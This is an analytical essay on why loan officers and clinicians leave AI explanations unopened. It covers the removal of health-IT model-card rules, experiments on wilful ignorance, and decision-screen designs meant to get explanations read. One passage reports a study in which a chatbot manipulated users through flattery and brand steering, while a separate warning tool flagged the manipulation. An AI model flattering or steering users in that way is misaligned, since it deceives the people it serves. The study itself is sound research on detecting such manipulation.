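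The regulator in charge of certification proposed to abolish the requirement before it was a year old. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025) wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It added, relying on the software developers who had to bear the cost of the requirement, that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.

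Without public evidence, we can't tell whether nobody opened the model cards or people opened them thousands of times and nobody published the figures. The regulator did have usage figures for other features, from tests that developers carried out in 2024. In the same proposal, it reported that customers of Epic, a large records company, had used its software to reconcile 66 million medications with records from other providers. Oddly, it cited this heavy use as a reason to drop the reconciliation requirement too, because developers would keep such a popular feature anyway. Good usage figures might therefore not have saved the model cards, but they would have shown whether anyone opened them.

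California's attorney general objected in February 2026, arguing that if the cards were hard to use, the regulator should improve them (California Department of Justice, 2026). The department had been investigating healthcare algorithms since 2022, and hospitals had told it that they depended on vendors' assurances and had little insight into how the tools worked. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is decent evidence that hospitals want the information, but it doesn't show that they opened it, and the ratings in the eye-tracking experiment are a reason not to assume that they did.

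Other critics said the regulator was looking for the wrong readers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, by the founder of a company called Precoh, argues that the attributes were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software, check compliance and monitor quality. The history only partly supports this. HHS announced the rule in 2023 as a way for "clinical users" to assess the algorithms behind their decisions, and Mondaq's *ONC steps into AI regulation* describes the attributes as information for end users. But the regulator's account of its original reasoning mentions both healthcare organisations and professionals, and decisions about both adopting a tool and using it.

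The right denominator for an opening rate depends on who the explanation is meant for. Suppose a hospital committee reads the cards for 30 tools before buying them, and the tools then produce 600,000 alerts a year that no clinician investigates further. The cards have an opening rate of 100% per purchase and 0.005% per alert. The rate also depends on who has access. A guide from ONC (2024), the same regulator, allowed hospitals to limit the source attributes to a group of users, and clinicians outside that group could not have opened them.

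The regulator issued its final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven. The proposal would have cut 34, so the regulator kept many criteria it had planned to cut, but it still removed the model card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers no longer have to meet the certification requirements for managing the risks of their predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments had opposed removing the cards, and some said the real readers were governance, purchasing and safety teams. One of the regulator's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, which is a stronger claim than it made in December 2025, when it said only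 that it had no public evidence of use. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

Without usage logs, the regulator could not show that the cards went unread, and their supporters could not show that anyone relied on them. A bank or hospital could face the same problem when a manager asks whether an explanation screen is worth its cost. From the day the screen goes live, the organisation should therefore log who opened each explanation, in what role, for which decision and at what time. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and keep records of their own reviews, including the alerts that staff override and the time each review takes. Those contracts could also require a log of who opens the cards.

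## Finding out why explanations stay closed

A usage log can show that a loan officer didn't open an explanation, but not why. He may not have had time. He may have expected to learn nothing useful, either correctly or because he underestimated the explanation. Or he may have preferred not to know what it contained. An organisation has to find out which reason applies, because a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, a shorter explanation will not attract an officer who is avoiding its contents.

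### Three motives for seeking information

*How People Decide What They Want to Know* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2020) proposed that people judge information by its likely effect on what they do, how they feel and what they understand. Each effect can be a reason to look or a reason not to. *Would You Want to Know?*, also by Sharot and Sunstein, gives the example of a US rule that made restaurants and cinemas display calories. When Sunstein, who worked on the rule in government, told a friend about it, she replied, "CASS RUINED POPCORN." The calorie count might help someone choose a smaller snack, but it might also make the evening less enjoyable.

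Some officers leave an explanation closed because they expect, rightly or wrongly, that it will not affect what they do. Others prefer not to know because they think it will make them feel worse. Officers who believe they already know how the model works have little desire to understand it better. The three motives (usefulness, feeling and understanding) have to outweigh the time an explanation takes.

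*Individual differences in information-seeking* (Kelly and Sharot, 2021) tested the theory in five studies with 543 participants, covering information about themselves, their finances and their health. In one study, 80 people imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence, and said how much they wanted to see each rating. They also said how useful it would be, how they would feel if they saw it and if they never did, and how often they thought about the trait. All three motives helped to predict what people wanted to know, and leaving any out made the predictions worse.

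Usefulness was the dominant motive for 20% of participants, feeling for 27.5% and understanding for 26.25%, while the rest had no dominant motive. An organisation that promotes its explanations only as useful may therefore have little effect on some of its staff. But feelings probably matter less to a loan officer reading about a stranger's debts than to someone about to learn what his friends think of him.

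A bank could ask its officers similar questions about a sample of recent cases. Officers who expect to feel worse after reading the reasons than after skipping them may be avoiding what the reasons contain. Their answers could suggest this but not prove it, because Kelly and Sharot's participants rated imagined information and never had to open anything. The physicians in the eye-tracking experiment also gave ratings that did not match what they had looked at, and an officer who is avoiding evidence of discrimination is unlikely to tell the bank.

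### When skipping the explanation makes sense

If an explanation takes 90 seconds to read, an officer who reads one for each of 40 applications spends an hour. Research on other kinds of information suggests that this could discourage officers from opening explanations. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews experiments in which people could find out how their choices would affect someone else. People were more likely to look when the information was cheap, and less likely under time pressure. Time pressure also seems to weaken the effect of explanations that people do see. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) cites work in which time pressure made people follow an AI's suggestions more, whatever the quality of the explanation.

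An officer may also have learned from experience that the explanation adds nothing. Researchers found this to be true of several explanations they tested in medicine and venture screening. Even a good explanation is useless to an officer who cannot act on it, for instance because the bank requires him to decline every applicant above 50.

Where officers do have discretion, the bank can check whether they open explanations when it could matter. The mistaken employment date in the earlier example added 15 points to the applicant's score. An error of that size would change the label of someone who scored 62, but not of someone who scored 95. Officers who choose sensibly should therefore open more explanations near the cut-off. If they do, a low overall opening rate may not be a problem. If they open equally few at every score, they are either too busy to look at explanations or have given up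 on them.

### The original experiments on wilful ignorance

Wilful ignorance is avoiding free information because knowing it would make a preferred choice harder to justify. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied it with a game. A participant chose between receiving $6 (option A) and $5 (option B). Another person would receive either $1 under A and $5 under B, or the reverse. The participant could click a button to find out which, at no cost.

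If option A leaves the other person with $1, choosing it earns the participant an extra $1 and costs the other person $4. When participants had to click to see the other person's payment, 44% chose without clicking. As a group, participants who had to click were less generous than those who saw both payments from the start. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind version, so people apparently use ignorance to look better to themselves, and not only to a researcher.

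Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. They found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. When people could choose whether to see the information, altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. But the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared, so a bank could not use the average to predict what its own officers will do.

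Much of this avoidance has nothing to do with protecting one's image. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) compared the original game with a version in which ignorance could not make anyone look better. Across 6,421 people, image concerns explained some of the avoidance, but much less than they had expected from earlier research. An earlier version of the paper, with 4,626 people, estimated that 66% to 81% of avoidance remained when image concerns were removed. If 44 people in 100 leave the button alone, that means 29 to 36 of them would have done so anyway. Exley and Kessler found evidence of other reasons, including laziness, inattention, confusion and a wish to avoid bad news. An employer who treated every closed explanation as a sign of bad faith would therefore usually be wrong.

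### Chan's loan experiment

Chan tested whether people avoid AI explanations in the same way. He recruited people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Each considered two real, unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve a $10,000 loan for the low-risk borrower alone, or approve loans for both. The money was real, but the lender would act only on responses drawn at random.

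Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, so they, like the lender, had a financial stake in repayment. Chan (2025) preregistered the other variations in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* and planned for 2,500 participants.

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The prediction | Always shown, or shown if the participant asked for it |
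| Access to the explanation | Always shown, never shown, or optional |
| Hint about an optional explanation | None, that the AI might use financial factors, or that it might use demographics |
| Personal details of the borrowers | Race and gender, or whether their phone number was odd or even |
| Content of the explanation | A vague description of how the AI works, the same plus SHAP results for financial factors, or the same plus SHAP results for financial factors, race and gender |

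About 80% of participants who had the choice asked for the prediction, but only about 45% asked for the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The repayment bonus increased demand for the prediction, but participants with that bonus were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation than those with fixed pay. The gap was about 10 points when participants learned that the explanation could help them check fairness. It shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial, and almost disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender.

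This pattern is hard to attribute to time, since a click took equally long under either bonus. It is also hard to attribute to a general lack of interest, since people whose bonus depended on repayment had more reason to learn why the AI thought someone would default, and they did want the prediction more. They couldn't have skipped the explanation to stay impartial, because the borrowers' profiles already stated race and gender, but skipping it let them avoid learning whether the AI had counted these against anyone.

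Indifference is harder to rule out. Someone whose bonus depends on repayment may skip a fairness check because fairness seems irrelevant to the job. But many participants did care once they knew. When the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Chan reports this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. The effect remained when he controlled for how accurate participants believed the AI to be, so they seem to have overridden it because they thought it unfair. People who expect to react this way have a reason to leave the explanation closed.

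The bonus explains only a small part of why explanations stayed closed, however. If 55% of participants skipped the explanation and the bonus made a difference of 8.8 points, roughly half of those on fixed pay must have skipped it too. Some of them may have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable discovery, but others were probably just trying to finish. A bank that changed only its bonus scheme should expect many explanations to stay closed.

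### Whether ignorance protects people from blame

Chan also asked participants to judge others who had made the selfish choice. They could reduce another participant's bonus by up to $10, at a cost to themselves of one cent per dollar. On average, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people on the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51.0% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the AI.

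Punishment cost only a cent per dollar, so the size of the penalties is weak evidence of what people would give up to punish a colleague. The difference between the penalties does suggest that choosing not to look made people seem worse. Other research has found that ignorance can reduce blame. Grossman and Hua cite one such experiment and suggest that the result depends on how observers assign responsibility.

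Using an AI may itself reduce the blame an officer faces. In *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, Dolan (2026) reports a study in which people were less outraged when an AI refused loans to minority applicants than when a person did. They were even more forgiving when told how the AI had learned its bias from historical data. Chan's participants also knew exactly what the other person had declined to find out, whereas in most banks nobody sees which explanations an officer left closed, so he may reasonably expect to escape blame.

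### From online participants to loan officers

The participants were not loan officers, and it is hard to say whether professionals would avoid explanations more or less. Loan officers may have far more than a dollar at stake, which should increase the temptation to avoid them. But they also have training, a supervisor and a career to protect, and they might find out about a biased model anyway from a complaint or an audit. Because they make similar decisions every day, they could learn that the explanations are usually harmless, or develop a habit of not looking. Chan's result is good evidence that pay can make people avoid explanations, but the effect is unlikely to be the same 8.8 points in a bank.

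The experiment also raises a question about what counts as an improvement. People who learned that race and gender had mattered moved away from the lender's most profitable choice. If each extra loan to a high-risk borrower loses $1,000 on average, and opening an explanation makes officers 7.4 percentage points more likely to grant one, each opening costs the bank $74, more than the $53.30 it gained in the earlier calculation.

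Some managers will count that as a loss and conclude that the explanation should stay closed. Others will say the bank should not have earned the $1,000, because it came from treating applicants differently by race or sex, which US law forbids lenders to do. They will see these overrides as corrections and also count the savings from avoided complaints and lawsuits. The bank needs to decide which view it takes before it encourages anyone to open explanations. Otherwise it may urge officers to look for unfairness and then penalise them for acting on it.

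### When people misjudge what an explanation is worth

People can also skip a helpful explanation for reasons other than moral discomfort. Beretta and Rinzivillo suggest two beliefs that could lead to this, though they did not test either. One is that the AI "usually gets things right, so why bother?" That is a poor reason to skip the explanation, because opening it was still worthwhile in the earlier calculation, where the bank's AI was right in 92% of cases. The other is "I already understand this", which people may think after using a system for a few weeks, even though they have noticed only superficial patterns.

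Chan's second experiment did test a mistake of this kind. Participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the applicant "high risk", and participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. To measure how much they valued it, Chan asked for the most they would pay. The computer then drew a random price, and participants bought the explanation at that price if it was no higher than their bid. It was best to bid exactly what the explanation was worth to them, because a lower bid risked missing a good purchase and a higher bid risked overpaying.

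Participants made one bid after seeing only the AI's label. They then found out from a free note that the applicant, as in the earlier example, had spent a two-year gap in employment on a training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. Participants then bid again.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the label is equally likely to come from the gap or from the applicant's debts, and 30% of people with this label repay. Before the note, a participant should predict default whichever feature the explanation shows, so they gain nothing by buying it.

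After the note, the right prediction depends on which feature produced the AI's label. If it was the gap, the AI has misread the applicant, and her chance of repaying might be 80%. If it was her debts, the training programme is irrelevant and her chance is still 30%. Without the explanation, a participant can only use the average of the two, 55%, and predict repayment. With it, the participant can predict repayment if the gap produced the label and default if her debts did.

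| | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying if the gap produced the label | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of repaying if debts produced the label | 30% | 30% |
| Correct predictions without the explanation | 70% | 55% |
| Correct predictions with the explanation | 70% | 75% |
| **Gain from the explanation** | **0 points** | **20 points** |

If a correct prediction pays a dollar, the explanation is now worth 20 cents. Yet participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation after reading the note. They seem to have felt that the note had settled the matter, when they had learned from it what to ask. The loan officer who knows about the takeover of the applicant's employer could make the same mistake. He may think he understands her employment history and doesn't need the AI's reasons, although he is best placed to notice that the AI has misread it.

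A short tutorial reversed the effect. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, planned to give a randomly chosen half of the participants a walk-through of two cases, showing that the note matters only if the explanation names the gap as the main feature. Among participants who had the tutorial, willingness to pay rose by 23.7% after the note. An initial bid of $1.00 would become about $1.24, compared with 74 cents without the tutorial.

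Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so boredom could have lowered the second bid. But boredom would have done this with or without the tutorial, so it cannot explain why the bids moved in opposite directions. How widely the finding applies is less clear. The tutorial prepared people for exactly the kind of problem they faced next, and may have led them to think they ought to value the explanation. Higher bids in an online experiment also don't show that officers would open more explanations at work months later. Still, two worked cases take little effort to add, and a bank can easily check whether they raise its opening rate.

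### Telling the causes apart

An organisation can learn more about why reviewers leave explanations closed by changing one thing for a random group of them than by asking them. If showing a one-line summary instead of a full page raises the opening rate, lack of time was part of the problem. If the tutorial raises it, some reviewers had misjudged how useful the explanation was. If neither helps, and the explanation has not been shown to improve decisions, the reviewers may be right to ignore it.

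A bank could copy Chan's comparison to test whether its loan officers prefer not to know what an explanation says. It would split the explanation into two links, one to the financial reasons and one to a check on whether race or sex affected the score. Each link's label must describe its contents truthfully. The bank would compare officers who earn a bonus for profitable loans with officers on a fixed salary. In this invented example, both groups open the financial reasons about equally often.

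| | Opened the financial reasons | Opened the check on race and sex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| Bonus for profitable loans | 43% | 23% | 20 points |

Clicking takes everyone the same amount of time, so it cannot explain the extra 15 points among officers with a bonus. Those officers may be avoiding the check, or they may be indifferent to it. To find out which, the bank could show the check to a random selection of officers without asking. If officers with a bonus then change their decisions, the information matters to them and they had probably been avoiding it. If they decide as before, they are more likely to be indifferent. The bank did not assign the bonuses at random, so it should also consider whether the two groups differ in other ways, such as the kinds of loan they handle.

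Several causes can operate at once. Grossman and Hua point out that the same situation may lead some people to look for excuses and others to fail to pay attention. A single officer can do both, if he is busy and also glad of a reason not to look. In the experiments Grossman and Hua review, people who had stayed ignorant by default readily looked once ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice. One clue, then, is whether an officer opens explanations whenever nothing uncomfortable is at stake. If he does, lack of time is not why he leaves the others closed.

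How an organisation introduces an explanation may matter too. Vu suggests that a strong moral emphasis threatens people's self-image and so encourages wilful ignorance, though she says this still needs testing. Chan's results are consistent with her suggestion, since the gap between the two bonuses was largest when participants thought of the explanation as a fairness check. A manager who suspects that officers are avoiding explanations might therefore do better to present them as a normal part of the file than to lecture officers about bias.

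| Cause | Sign by which to recognise it | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening costs too much time | Reviewers open fewer explanations of every kind when the queue is long, and more when the explanation is shorter | Make the explanation quicker to reach and read, or allow time for it |
| The reviewer rightly expects nothing useful | Reviewers tried the explanation and stopped, and tests find no improvement in decisions | Repair the explanation, limit it to cases where it could change the decision, or withdraw it |
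| The reviewer misjudges its usefulness | Tests show that the explanation helps, but reviewers skip it even when they know something the AI does not, and a short tutorial raises the opening rate | Train reviewers with worked cases, and prompt them when their own information bears on the AI's reasons |
| The reviewer prefers not to know | Reviewers open financial reasons but avoid those about race or sex, especially when their pay favours one decision, and change their decisions when they cannot avoid the information | Change what reviewers gain from not knowing, show the information automatically, or make them answerable for not looking |

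## Placing the explanation in the decision screen

An officer may leave the link to an explanation unopened because they are too busy or because they would rather not know what it says. A bank can influence both kinds of officer by changing the screen where they make decisions. The table lists six ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Link | "High risk", with a link marked "Reasons" |
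| Link with a reason to open it | The same link, with the line "Short time in current job raised this score. Do the payslips agree?" |
| Automatic display | The main reasons, already open beside the score |
| Own judgement first | The application alone, until he enters a provisional decision |
| Question | The reasons, and a question he must answer from them before he submits |
| Block | "Approve" and "Decline" buttons that do not work until he opens the reasons |

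Stronger steps should get reviewers to open explanations more often, but they take more time, and the evidence that they improve decisions is mixed. None of the steps helps when reviewers are right to ignore an explanation, because it would only make them spend time on something useless.

### A link, and a reason to click it

A link costs almost nothing to add and serves officers who already want the explanation. The bank can help them by putting the link right beside the score, since few clinicians in the New York genetics study reached the section that held the results. But many people will skip even a free explanation one click away, as Chan found. An officer who prefers not to know can also ignore the link without anyone noticing.

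The link should open the reasons on the same page. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with AI tools and found that the clinicians disliked layered or nested screens. Linking to evidence may also be safer than linking to more prose. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust an AI's right and wrong answers alike, while clickable sources encouraged them to rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

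Adding a reason to open the link helps officers who underestimate the explanation's value, as Chan's participants did once they knew about the applicant's training programme. A line about the payslips could correct this by showing the officer how the information he already has bears on the AI's reasons. The line has to be about the case in front of him, because he would soon stop noticing the words "View important information" if they appeared on every application.

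An experiment with chatbots suggests that a short, well-timed message can change decisions. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without help, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them towards. When a separate tool warned them as soon as it detected manipulation, they followed 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand made no significant difference. The warnings were about manipulation, not the reasons for a prediction. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

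To write such a line, the software has to find something worth pointing out, for instance by comparing the employment date in the application with the one on the payslips. If most of its warnings are false alarms, officers will learn to ignore them. Giving a reason to open the explanation can also put people off. An officer who is avoiding the subject of fairness, as some of Chan's participants seemed to be, will not click on a label that reminds him of it.

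The bank should not judge the reason by the opening rate alone. An officer who reads the line about the payslips may go straight to them without clicking the link. He has used part of the explanation, but the log will record it as unopened.

### Showing the explanation automatically

Displaying the explanation automatically saves busy officers a click, which helps a little. It matters more for officers who prefer not to know, because they can no longer leave the explanation unopened. In the experiments on wilful ignorance, people behaved more altruistically when they could not avoid the information. A bank that suspects its officers of avoiding the check on race and sex therefore has good reason to put the result on the screen.

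The officer can still ignore an explanation that appears automatically on the decision screen. The physicians in the eye-tracking experiment had explanations on screen, but only about a tenth of their fixations on the AI screen were on the explanations. If a fluent rationale discourages officers from checking the file, automatic display will spread the problem to every case.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care, and showed them a prototype that predicted which patients would deteriorate. Half of the 14 asked for simple, concise and optional explanations, and five wanted to take them in at a glance. Six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. But the clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues studied disliked probabilistic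 language, so a hospital should test its wording before it displays percentages.

Wanting explanations to be optional seems to conflict with disliking nested screens. A reasonable compromise is to always show the two or three largest reasons and put the rest behind one link. The officer would see "Missed payments +14" and "Debt payments +12" and could open the full list. However, a short list can leave out the reason that matters. In the running example, the ten points for the applicant's six months in her job come third, so showing only two reasons would hide the mistake.

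Studies of prescribing alerts provide some field evidence, though not about AI explanations. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 (84%) reported that alerts improved prescribing, including eight of the 13 randomised trials. All four studies of passive alerts, which appear on the screen but need no response, reported an improvement, but none was a randomised trial. Most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria, and few measured whether patients did better. The review is decent evidence that information can work without interrupting anyone, but it cannot show that passive alerts work as well as interruptive ones.

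A hospital can go further and fill in the recommended action. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a trial of an alert for primary care patients with kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. The alert came with orders already ticked for a new medicine or changed dose, a blood test, and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. Of the 1,243 times it appeared, clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. They signed the recommended orders from within the alert only about a third of the time. They seem to have been reluctant to commit to the orders on the spot.

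A default therefore influences professionals less than a designer might hope. A pre-ticked box also makes it easier to accept a recommendation without reading the reasons, so it is unsuitable here. If the bank wants a default, it should display the explanation automatically and leave the decision blank.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

Whether people use an explanation on the screen depends partly on how much work it saves them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 online participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups, it also highlighted its path through the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone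 who followed it closely could catch the error.

The first study varied the size of the maze. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted path as without it. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, the path reduced overreliance. Small mazes take little effort to solve, so the path saves hardly any, but following the path through a large maze is much quicker than solving it.

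In the second study, some participants received the path in words instead ("left, up, right, up"). Tracing each word on the maze was hard work, and these participants overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path and did no better than people who received no explanation. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, so the difference must have come from the effort of using them.

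The third study tested how far an obvious explanation could reduce overreliance. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The result is encouraging, but the design relied on the researchers knowing where the AI had gone wrong, which a bank does not know. If a bank's software could recognise every error, it could correct the score without showing anyone the explanation.

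A bank's software can mark places where an error is likely, for example by highlighting the line about the applicant's job if the date on the form differs from the one on her payslips. The officer reviewing the application could then resolve that discrepancy instead of rereading the whole file. A heatmap on an X-ray is harder to improve in this way, because a radiologist who knows which areas influenced the AI still has to diagnose the patient.

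In the final study, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand. This supports the researchers' account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. But it is only partly reassuring for lending, because an explanation that is easy to read can still be hard to check. Anyone can see when a path through a maze is wrong, but an officer can read that debt added 12 points and have no idea whether it should have.

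The bank can test this by timing its officers. Suppose they take six minutes to assess an application from the file alone and five minutes to check the AI's reasons against the same documents. The explanation then saves only one minute, so many officers will probably accept the score without checking the reasons. If links to the right documents cut the check to 40 seconds, more officers should find it worth doing.

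### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

In one form of cognitive forcing, a bank hides both the score and the reasons until the officer has entered a provisional decision. He then sees the AI's result as a second opinion. If it differs from his own, he has a reason to find out why, which may help if he usually assumes the explanation has nothing to add.

In the best-known experiment on such steps, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, but it was wrong a quarter of the time because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. The researchers analysed data from 199 participants, who each worked under two randomly chosen conditions.

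Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. Others had to go through one of three forcing steps. They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. A final group had no AI. The table combines the three forcing steps because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

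| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing steps reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, but people were still much worse at spotting the right ingredient than those who had never seen the AI's wrong suggestion. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, and accuracy in those cases rose by 19 points, which should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. People must therefore have done about five points worse when the AI was right.

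The button in this experiment hid the AI's suggestion as well as the explanation, so participants who did not click it had to solve the problem alone. By contrast, a loan officer who ignores the "Reasons" link still sees the words "high risk". The experiment is therefore no evidence that hiding only the explanation would reduce overreliance.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, gained most. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by their scores on a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of people in the upper half who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. In the lower half, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both halves improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) in choosing which ingredient to remove.

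People in the upper half also trusted and liked the forcing steps less than immediate display. Across all participants, those who liked and trusted a design more tended to perform worse with it when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose its screen by officers' preference might therefore pick the one that least protects them from the AI's mistakes.

In a later study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with AI recommendations. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. A step that helps people notice a missing potato may not help them make a judgement that even experts could disagree on. The work of loan officers and recruiters is also much closer to risk assessment than to nutrition.

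A 2025 hiring experiment at the University of Washington tested a step taken before reviewers see any applications. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. People who worked alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Taking an implicit association test first made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes. This test measures how quickly a person connects race with social status. At best, it prepares recruiters to question what they are about to see. It is not a way to get people to read an explanation, because it contained nothing about the AI's reasons.

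Making a first judgement takes as long as a full review, if the officer does it properly. Suppose he needs six minutes per application without the AI and three with it. The step then loses the three minutes the AI was saving, or two hours over 40 applications. He can easily get that time back by entering a quick guess to make the score appear. An officer who has committed to an answer may also defend it when the AI is right. If the bank has time for the step only in some cases, it has to select them before the officer sees the score.

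### Asking a question about the explanation

Requiring officers to answer a question about an explanation makes it harder for them to close it unread. After the reasons appear, the screen might display the question "Which document would show whether the applicant's time in her job is correct?" and accept the decision only after the officer has answered. This helps when officers open explanations out of habit. Answering takes time, and somebody has to write questions that can't be answered by guessing.

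The choice of question matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds in AI-assisted writing. An AI gave 214 people a plan and a draft for each of five workplace tasks, and three of the five contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, and others did both or neither.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no question. These results are weaker than the abstract's description of the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing overreliance. Overreliance was highest among people who answered the what-if question, although participants thought that question the more helpful of the two.

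The results for accuracy conflict. In the raw figures, people who answered the question about assumptions were the most accurate. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, they had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who got no question. Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the group with no question and only 45 in the group asked about assumptions. If the less patient people dropped out, those who stayed might have been more careful whatever they were asked. The experiment is a good reason to test the wording of a question rather than assume that any question will help.

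In the chatbot experiment, requiring a written reply to the warning brought no clear benefit. Participants who had to reply followed 63.0% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those who only saw the warning. The difference was not statistically significant, so requiring a reply may have done no harm. But replying took extra effort, which is a reason to try the warning alone first.

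A question can also replace part of the explanation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at telling good claims from bad when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an ordinary explanation or no feedback. To leave the conclusion to the officer, the bank might change "Debt payments are 45% of income, so the applicant is high risk" to "Debt payments are 45% of income. Does that make this applicant high risk?"

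Partial explanations rely on a similar idea. They leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that the reader has to work out the rest. In a study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the full solution. Leaving something out may make people think, but it also removes material they could have checked. A bank that has a complete and checkable list of reasons should probably show the whole list.

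An officer who sees the same question 40 times a day will learn which answer lets him continue. The bank can vary the question and ask it only occasionally. It can also check the answers in test cases it has planted, where it knows what a careful reader would have noticed.

### Blocking the decision until the explanation is open

A block stops the officer from submitting a decision until he has opened the explanation. This overcomes forgetfulness and habit, and removes the option of staying ignorant by leaving a link closed. It raises the opening rate to 100%, but the officer can still click "Decline" without reading the explanation.

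The clearest field evidence about strong blocks comes from a drug-interaction alert rather than an AI explanation. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial with 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, which began in August 2006. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

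For half of the clinicians, the software now blocked the second order and displayed a message prohibiting the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To place the order anyway, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a type of pneumonia. The other clinicians still received the usual phone calls from pharmacists.

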